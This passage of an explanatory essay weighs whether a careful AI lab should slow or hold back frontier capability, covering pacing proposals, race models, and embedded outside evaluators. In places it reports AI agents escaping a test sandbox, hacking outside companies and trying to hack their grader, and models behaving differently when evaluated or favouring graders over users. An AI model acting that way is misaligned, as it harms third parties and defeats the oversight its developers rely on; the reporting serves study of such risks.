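# Should a careful AI lab hold back? Restraint and leadership at the capability frontier

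## What it means for a lab to hold back

A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the heads of some of them have warned that such systems carry serious risks. Each lab has to decide how much capability to build and how fast. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including systems that have not been released. Restraint is a lab's choice to build or release less capability than it could, or later than it could. People who worry about AI disagree on whether restraint by a careful lab makes the world safer or merely leaves the frontier to less careful labs.

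Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If a lab declines to build the technology, he wrote, humanity loses the benefits or authoritarian powers end up with AI, "while building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic had tried to build carefully and still succeed commercially, in order to push rivals to compete on safety, a strategy Amodei calls a race to the top. By September 2026 he had concluded that this was no longer enough and that capability growth had to slow so that safety work could keep up. Slowing the frontier without halting it is called pacing. Amodei is an interested party, since his company sells strong models and benefits from the view that a careful lab does good by selling them.

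Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Its more than 1,200 signatories, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, say no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, all players do better if everyone holds back than if none do, but each does better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do. The comparison fits only if a lab would rather continue when its rivals have stopped, and a lab whose leaders fear a catastrophe might not.

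### Less harm, or less influence

When people say that a lab "reduces its impact" by holding back, they can mean that AI does less harm or that the lab has less say in how AI turns out. Much of the argument about restraint happens because the two sides have different meanings in mind.

For harm, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a rough equation from the study of industrial accidents:

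Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), sitting far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). For an AI lab, a weaker model lowers the hazard and a narrower release lowers the exposure. Delay can lower vulnerability if other people use the time to repair their software and adapt their institutions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had this last effect in mind when he said, according to Axios, that pacing might give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

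A lab's influence is separate from the harm its own systems do. A lab may affect what its rivals copy, what legislators ask for and where researchers choose to work. If a careful lab shuts down, its systems do no more harm and its influence is gone, but the total harm from AI depends on what the remaining labs build, and on whether they would have built it differently with the careful lab still around. A lab can also reduce the harm its systems might do without losing influence. If it finishes a powerful model and doesn't release it to the public, the model's potential for misuse falls, while officials and competitors may give the lab more attention than before.

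### Who is at the frontier, and who is careful

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appear on most lists of frontier developers, but it is unclear where the list should end. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers fear Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are closing the gap. Unreleased systems also count towards the frontier, so outsiders cannot always tell who is ahead. Amodei wants new legislation to apply only to companies that build the most capable models or come near them. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of an article from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, points out that he sets no threshold in computing power or capability and would leave a regulator to draw the line. That line would determine whether the rules cover start-ups and open-weight developers.

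"Careful" has no agreed threshold either, though there is some agreement about what to look at. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties the risk of misuse to a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He ties the risk of losing control to how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's inner workings, and whether it is willing to hold the model back "when something looks wrong". Hendrycks and Mazeika look at the developer's safety culture, its leaders' judgement, whether it has a safety team, and how many people and how much computing power that team gets. They add that competition and production targets can make a developer reckless, leading teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs.

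Holding back also includes security, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may not share its developer's scruples. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and, by the company's own count, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

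Critics with opposing views dispute the label "careful". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, compared with which a delay of weeks is tiny. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, took nearly the opposite view in 2025, calling Anthropic's warnings a fear-based strategy for capturing its regulators. Calling a lab "careful" can therefore mean, at best, that it is more careful than a named rival in some respect that can be checked.

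### The forms of restraint

A lab can hold back by training a less capable system than it could, starting training later, delaying the release of a finished system, restricting who may use it, or moving staff and computing power from capability work to safety work. Training a less capable system, training later and moving resources slow the frontier if the lab is leading. A trailing lab that does the same falls further behind without slowing the frontier. Delaying or restricting a release slows only public access, since the system already exists. All of these options require a developer to give up capability, money or time to make a system safer. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the competitive side of this trade-off.

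The most direct way for a lab to hold back is to build a deliberately weaker system. This is also the hardest to specify, because the lab needs some measure of the capability it is forgoing. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to UA.News, a company would have to show reliable protection against the risks of the next level of capability before moving to it, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next stretch of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, so limits based on it would be hard to compare between companies.

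Anthropic said the same day that it would start pretraining its next flagship model in January at the earliest instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Smaller research runs continued in the meantime, and UA.News reports Amodei as saying that they will make up for part of the delay, but far from all of it. Outsiders have to take both dates on trust because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic is the only source for them. Its writer still believes that the schedule changed, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

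Along with the later start, the lab moved engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring. UA.News reports that dozens have already moved and more than 100 others will follow, whereas La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that more than 100 have already been reassigned. Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of the slowdown, because work done in the name of safety can raise capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of training on users' preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model trained on their preferences tends to become more capable in general.

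When a lab delays releasing a model, its own researchers can keep working with it, and the gap between what exists and what the public knows widens. In an October 2026 post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Mythos had been part of the frontier since February, regardless of who was allowed to use it.

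There are still indirect effects on the frontier. The lab forgoes revenue that could pay for the next training run. Its rivals lose a chance to fast-follow, which means making progress by using the leader's products, published methods, data or secrets. For instance, rivals without access to a stronger model's outputs cannot train their own models on them, a technique called distillation.

Restricting a model's release also does nothing to prevent accidents that happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies.

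Restricting access to a model can slow the frontier only when the restriction binds the lab's own researchers. Anthropic has announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it for two weeks. Safety, alignment (work on making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) and security research are exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Amodei would like the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

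### Tail impact

A careful lab might decide against holding back because it thinks only the leading labs have much effect on the course of AI. Their effect would be a tail impact, meaning one that is far larger than typical and that few actors achieve.

Such effects tend to appear where the factors behind success multiply. The sum of three normally distributed quantities is also normally distributed, with few extreme cases, but their product has a long tail. The rare case that scores high on every factor lands far above the rest, while a single factor near zero makes the whole product small. Success that attracts more success also lengthens the tail, as when a strong early record brings a researcher better collaborators, who help produce a stronger record.

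AI safety researchers took up the idea in 2022 as advice on choosing people and projects. A researcher's time, taste, drive, creativity and computing power multiply, so most of the value comes from the few who have enough of each. The advice came with the condition that safety research should avoid speeding up general capabilities. It was not an argument for a careful company to take the lead, which Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected the same year. They wrote that some research teams may claim the purest motives and conclude that they must race ahead of the competition. They called it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably sustain a large advantage over the whole field. Even a lab that did so would not necessarily reduce risk more than it would by putting the extra resources into safety research.

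Still, it is easy to see how someone could stretch the idea from researchers to labs. If a lab's good influence is roughly its care multiplied by its capability, then a scrupulous lab with weak models has little influence, and so does a leading lab that takes no care. Strong models bring in revenue, which pays for computing power and attracts researchers, who build stronger models. The labs in front also meet new dangers first. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, then unreleased, had found and exploited security flaws that had sat unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios credits the disclosure with jolting the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper to the industry. A lab with a weaker model would have had nothing comparable to disclose. (Anthropic had this effect with a model it was holding back from release, which is awkward for anyone who thinks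 that influence requires selling the best product.)

How far forward a lab has to be to have influence is less clear. Amodei's example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz reads him as admitting that this can work from second or joint first place. *AI as Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection, that AI has its impact when people turn better methods into applications and the applications spread. If so, those who put AI to use, well behind the frontier, have a good deal of influence. Tail impact can also be harmful, because a lab with an outsized effect on the course of AI can do serious damage when it makes a mistake.

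### Delay and lead: an illustration

Suppose a careful lab is on track to reach some level of capability with a lead of L months over its nearest rival. If the lab delays by d months, it also delays the rival by a fraction f of that time, because the rival makes part of its progress by fast-following. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates for real labs.

Count the months from the date on which the lab would have arrived without the delay. The lab now arrives at month d and the rival at month L + f·d. The frontier moves when the first of them arrives, so it slips by the smaller of d and L + f·d. The lab stays ahead as long as d < L + f·d, which for any f below 1 is the same as

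d < L / (1 − f)

With a lead of three months (L = 3), the results are:

| Delay (d) | Share (f) | The frontier slips by | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 0 | 1.5 months | the careful lab, by 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months | the rival, by 3 months |
| 1.5 months | 0.5 | 1.5 months | the careful lab, by 2.25 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 6 months | a tie |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 9 months | the rival, by 3 months |

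When the rival does not depend on the leader at all (f = 0), the lab can delay by up to its three-month lead without being overtaken. After a six-week delay, it is still in front. A six-month delay holds the frontier back by only three months, because the rival then overtakes and the lab's remaining three months of delay have no effect on the frontier. With f = 0.5, the lab can delay for up to six months before the rival overtakes it. Each further month of delay still holds the frontier back by half a month, but with the rival in front. A rival that depended entirely on the leader (f = 1) would never overtake, however long the delay. Much of the dispute over unilateral restraint, the kind that does not depend on what other developers do, is therefore about the values of L and f, and estimates of actual leads vary.

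The example leaves out rivals who speed up. A competitor that sees the leader pause may raise more money, hire the leader's impatient staff or skip some testing to try to overtake it. This makes f negative in the formula. With f = −0.5, a six-week delay still leaves the careful lab ahead by about three weeks, but a six-month delay does not delay the frontier at all, because the rival arrives on the date the careful lab would have arrived had it not held back.

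A fixed f is also too simple. A rival that has caught up has nobody left to follow, so f should shrink as the lead does. The formula leaves out what the lab does during its delay, so d is the same for six weeks of security work as for six idle weeks. And a lab that wants to use its lead to work on safety has to guess how large the lead is, because the rival's best system may be unreleased.

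## The case for staying at the frontier

Most people who want careful labs to stay at the frontier agree that frontier AI is dangerous. They argue that somebody will build it anyway, and that a lab that falls behind loses its influence over how it is built. OpenAI adopted an early version of this view in its 2018 Charter, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, so it treated leadership as a means it could in principle give up. The five principles that Altman (2026) set out for the company in *Our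 principles* contain no such clause. He wrote that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and he emphasized getting AI to as many people as possible.

Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, made a narrower argument. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), safety research needs large models, so some institution that cares about safety has to have them. The company acknowledged that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As a compromise, it left most of its capability research unpublished and kept the first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

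Amodei's essay of November 2026 is the current statement of the case. He writes that a lab should show by example that responsible practices are possible, and let market-like forces push the rest of the industry to adopt them. He denies that this race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says the leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

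### Taking the place of a less careful lab

Anthropic's founders, Amodei writes, believed they could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". It is possible to write that comparison down. Suppose that a careless lab would cause a catastrophe with probability r if it reached some dangerous level of capability first, and a careful lab with the lower probability c. Let p be the chance that the careful lab gets there first if it stays in the race. Its presence also speeds up the field, which adds some risk a, and leads rivals to copy its practices, which removes some risk b. Staying in lowers the total risk when

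p × (r − c) + b > a

With invented figures of r = 10%, c = 6% and p = 0.25, taking the careless lab's place removes one percentage point of risk. If the extra competition adds two points, the careful lab lowers overall risk only if its example reduces its rivals' risk by more than one point.

Nobody has measured these quantities, but they help show where people disagree. Amodei thinks a developer can make c very small by making the right choices. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are good enough, which would put c close to r. Amodei's admission about speeding up the field means that a is above zero.

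There is better evidence that p is not negligible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as the company currently winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock-market listing on the way. Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, treats this as a reason to distrust Amodei as the person to set the pace. A lab has to be winning to displace anyone, but that position also gives it a strong financial incentive to conclude that it should carry on.

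To displace its rivals, the careful lab would also have to take customers, staff and computing power from them. But some of its resources may be new to the field, because investors who see several strong contenders may fund them all. In that case, the careful lab would join its rivals without replacing any of them.

### The selection argument

A second argument for staying in front concerns what happens to the order of the labs over time. It has four premises:

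1. Where no law requires a safety measure, careful labs adopt it and reckless labs do not.
2. Safety measures slow down the labs that adopt them.
3. A lab that falls behind tends to fall further behind, because stronger models attract investment and help to build their successors.
4. Reckless labs are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.

If all four are true, restraint by careful labs puts a more reckless lab in the lead. This can happen even if no lab becomes less careful, because the careful labs slow down and the others overtake them by keeping their pace.

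The fourth premise is close to true by definition. The first premise looks weaker after the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic was the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary pause in some of its advanced training. Each lab paused after its own models had recently taken unauthorised actions, and a reputation for care does not predict which labs paused. However, these are only two cases, and a lab that kept training after a similar incident would have had no pause to announce.

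A leading lab that slows down for a safety measure keeps its place if the delay is short enough compared with its lead, as the earlier illustration showed. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points, yet Karpf finds it in front. Either the sacrifices were smaller than Amodei suggests or other advantages made up for them, and neither possibility fits a strong version of the second premise.

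The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it a careful lab could slow down and catch up later. This premise has become more plausible. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. A small lead will grow if each lab's progress depends on its own best model, but not if followers can take most of what they need from the leader.

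Even if every premise holds, the argument does not justify a careful lab keeping up by any means. A lab that protects its position by skipping expensive safety measures becomes more like the labs it worried about. The argument supports legislation at least as well as it supports leadership, because no lab gains an advantage by refusing a measure that binds them all.

### Researchers and customers

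Amodei's main evidence that good practices benefit the companies that adopt them is his account of recruitment, in which companies take more interest in a practice after losing job candidates to a competitor that has it. He says the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens implicitly and in many places at once. That would also make it hard for outsiders to check. There is no independent record of how many candidates chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, or of how the companies they turned down responded.

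Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite whichever practice Anthropic is proud of, and the company that lost the candidate then gets a false idea of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, relying on Axios, reports that Anthropic surged to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon. Some of the new customers may have approved of the refusal, while others may just have heard of the company through the publicity. The same dispute lost the company business, because the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps federal contractors from using its products.

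People who join a lab because they care about safety may want other things once they are there. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the essay left out incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. He also complained that the essay did not explain whether other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or why they should. Amodei's story about recruits responds to the second complaint but does little to address the first, because a lab that hires thousands of people for their interest in safety also gives them a stake in its growth.

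### Safety research on the strongest models

In 2023 Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. Researchers also have to learn how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models.

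The same essay described valuable safety research that did not need frontier models. Anthropic's researchers had begun to reverse-engineer small language models. They also planned to study traits such as deception by deliberately training them into models too weak to do harm, and ruled out doing so with models capable of serious damage. The need for frontier models therefore applies to only part of safety research, though perhaps the most urgent part.

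Amodei has since made the claim stronger. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, safety researchers did need the field to get this far. But having so much to learn from current models is also a reason to pause and study them. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The research argument for having current frontier models therefore now supports delaying more capable ones.

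Recent results support the need for strong models, though some of the most useful results came from outside groups. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers' intentions, has studied OpenAI's models together with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several findings from this collaboration. One is that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Another is that as reinforcement learning (training by rewarding outputs that score well) continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for, or over what OpenAI's leadership has said it wants. To see the second effect, researchers have to compare versions of a capable model from different points in its training, and few people outside a frontier lab have access to those versions.

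The incident that did most to change Amodei's mind supports the same conclusion. The victims of OpenAI's escaped agents in July included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested models just before public release, and that a test then could not have caught this problem because it arose long before. Amodei drew lessons for Anthropic from a model that a rival had built and a nonprofit had examined.

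The work therefore required access to frontier models during training. Defenders of the research argument can reply that the owner decides who gets access, and the record supports them. METR had wanted to survey misalignment at OpenAI broadly and to analyse internal incidents, but according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first phase of its agreement covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project confined to OpenAI's internal alignment tests. A lab that trains its own models can start such work without negotiating, which is a real advantage of being at the frontier. Legislators could remove much of that advantage by giving qualified outsiders a right of access.

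### A hearing from governments

Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos showed that a lab with a very capable model can get a government's attention. Such a lab has less influence over how the government reacts. The Next Web traced the company's first half of 2026, from Amodei's 19,000-word essay on the risks to civilisation, through the Pentagon's designation, to a clash with the White House. Its writer judged that no AI company has done more to warn the public or had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally".

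Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 also got a mixed reception. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) notes that they contain more detail and more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied the same evening that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and promoted a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar was clearly paying attention to the head of a leading lab, but he asked for more than any leading lab had proposed, so his position is unlikely to have come from one.

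According to Atlas Daily, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for binding limits on AI, thinks the companies used their influence to stall meaningful regulation for years, and so created the race they now give as their excuse. He says the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In his defence, Amodei can point out that he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop US states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace state rules. Both accounts assume that frontier labs influence legislators, but they differ over whether the labs have used that influence for or against regulation.

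### What rivals copied

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out how it meant to assess and contain catastrophic risks from its models. The company has since said it hoped the policy would make safeguards a requirement for training and launching its own models, and encourage other developers to introduce similar policies.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre for AI governance, calls Anthropic's framework the first of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs within months, before any law required it. Later adopters had a further reason, because at a 2024 summit in Seoul governments got many developers to promise to write such a policy, and California and other jurisdictions afterwards based regulation on the frameworks. Most likely, Anthropic supplied a template,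 a few close competitors took it up, and governments then made it the norm.

Copying can also lower standards, since companies that follow a prominent lab's good example may also follow when it retreats. When Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in 2026, GovAI hoped that other companies would adopt the risk reports introduced in the new version of its policy, but worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

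The second practice to spread was the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman responded by promising that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies then made rather different arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI.

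| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's own practices | Whether models work against oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers |
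| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo Research can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research's arrangement is one of four that OpenAI announced in November. Mowshowitz welcomes them as serious, voluntary work with credible partners, but thinks they fall far short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, and the evaluators can't see the company's internal chat and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired call the plan a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why auditors were still haggling over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them the access an employee has, and that nobody had a good answer.

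Anthropic's example seems to have led OpenAI to make a quick promise and then carry out a weaker version of it, though it is uncertain how far the example caused even that. OpenAI tied its announcement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the step to political pressure and notes that California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can at most have sped up the step, since Reuters had reported a month earlier that both labs were negotiating with outside reviewers.

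The July break-in is a more serious rival explanation, because it put pressure on the whole industry. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for changing course, and OpenAI had already worked with METR on an investigation of the incident by the time Anthropic made its pledge. The idea also did not originate with a lab, since METR and others had argued for years that tests just before release were not enough. Outside pressure may have shaped Anthropic's own terms too. Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its first such partnership, concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

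### Leading by example from second place

Mowshowitz objected in December 2026 that a careful lab may not need to lead in capability if rivals will copy a good practice from whoever adopts it. He argued that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. A lab in second or joint first place could run the safety race while doing less to drive the race to superintelligence.

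Amodei writes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that is not leading, just less powerfully. He does not estimate how much less. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model in September 2023, when Anthropic published the scaling policy that 11 companies went on to imitate. When Anthropic promised embedded evaluators three years later, it was arguably in front, and its closest rival followed with a weaker version. These two cases differ in too many other ways to show that a lab's position is irrelevant, but they make it hard to argue that a lab loses its influence as soon as it drops out of first place. A lab two years behind might have little influence, because its rivals would have little reason to fear losing staff or customers to it.

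Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic sets a good enough example. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their effects on the economy and society. But he says Amodei's essay asserts, without defending the claim, that good management and moderate caution will also be enough for much stronger systems. If they are not enough, every company that copies Anthropic adopts an inadequate standard, and the acceleration has achieved very little.

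Amodei's defence rests partly on Anthropic's record of giving up revenue and lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into its choice by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023, Anthropic put the burden of proof the other way round, writing that it should always act as though safety might turn out to be essentially unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

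## The case for holding back, even alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts complained that people who feared extinction from AI would take on the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She had spent months collecting their reasons, one of which was that if careful people slow down, they lose an arms race to reckless ones. Grace was only tentatively in favour of slowing down, and she had governments, funders and individual researchers in mind as well as labs. But her answers to the arms-race objection apply directly to a lab considering holding back alone, since it has to expect its rivals to carry on.

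### When racing is a mistake

Grace models an arms race as a game between two players. A player uses up one unit to build weapons, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes all ten units that the other owns. A player who builds alone therefore gains nine units, and the other loses ten. If both build, each loses one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

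She then changes one rule, so that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed. Both players lose their ten units, and whoever built also loses the unit it cost. With a careful lab and a rival as the players, and the careful lab's payoff first in each pair, the game looks like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| Lab builds | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

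If the lab builds, it gets −11 whatever the rival does. If it holds back, it gets 0 when the rival also holds back and −10 when the rival builds. Holding back is better in both cases, so a rival's determination to build is no reason to build first.

Grace acknowledges that few people are that pessimistic. She also works out a milder game, in which building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If the world survives, the rules of the arms race apply again.

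| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| Lab builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now the lab does best by copying its rival. It should hold back if the rival does (0 against −1) and build if the rival builds (−6 against −10).

With Grace's other figures unchanged, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the rival does if it is above 90%. Between those values, the lab should match its rival. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. On Grace's figures, a lab that put the chance at 10% or 20% should race, which weakens the case for holding back alone.

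But Grace says she made the figures up, and two of her assumptions favour racing. She treats losing to the rival as being as bad as extinction, and she assumes a second lab adds no danger once the first is building. Suppose instead that the winner takes 2 units from the loser, each lab still loses 10 in an extinction, and the chance of extinction is 10% if one lab builds and 20% if both race. Holding back is then narrowly better again, at 0 against −0.2 for building if the rival holds back, and −2.8 against −3 if the rival builds. A lab can therefore have good reason to hold back alone even if it doesn't think doom is nearly certain, provided it sees a rival's success as a setback rather than a disaster.

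In a more detailed model, Grace lets each lab divide its effort between safety and capability. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capability. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing extinction and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival has a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is safe. If the careful lab puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero. In the model it should still do this, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. If half the safety removes half the risk, the danger from unsafe AI falls by about seven percentage points, while letting the rival win adds at most five points of risk.

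The friends Grace argued with replied that nobody knows whether the other side would use the research. If it uses none of it, the careful lab will have lost the race without making the winner any safer.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having good reason to. This is her answer to the many people who find it strange to deny that AI is a race when the labs say they are racing. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. In a 2023 TIME article, she pointed out that one side can always, in theory, win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

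### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Grace also disputes the belief that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and later accepted guidelines that banned certain experiments. Countries have hardly pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they made no explicit agreement not to and might have gained a competitive advantage. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. People can be slow to take up something valuable even without concerns about safety. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until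 1939.

These examples are good evidence that commercial and national incentives can be weaker than they look, but weaker evidence that one company can achieve much by holding back. In most of them, a regulator, a profession or a court backed the restraint and could stop people who defied it. Cloning comes closest to what a lab acting alone would hope for, because restraint spread between countries without a treaty. Grace thinks this can happen when people in different places have similar reasons for caution. If building a dangerous AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information about the danger might achieve much of what an agreement would.

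Grace's critics doubted that restraint would delay dangerous AI long enough to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that an extra year is worth having because safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift fast when new evidence arrives, as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic. A single lab may gain less than a year, however, because it can delay the frontier only by its own lead plus any delay it causes among its followers. Grace also acknowledges that a lab with a limited lead might do better to hold back later, when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones.

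### Pure motives and scarce resources

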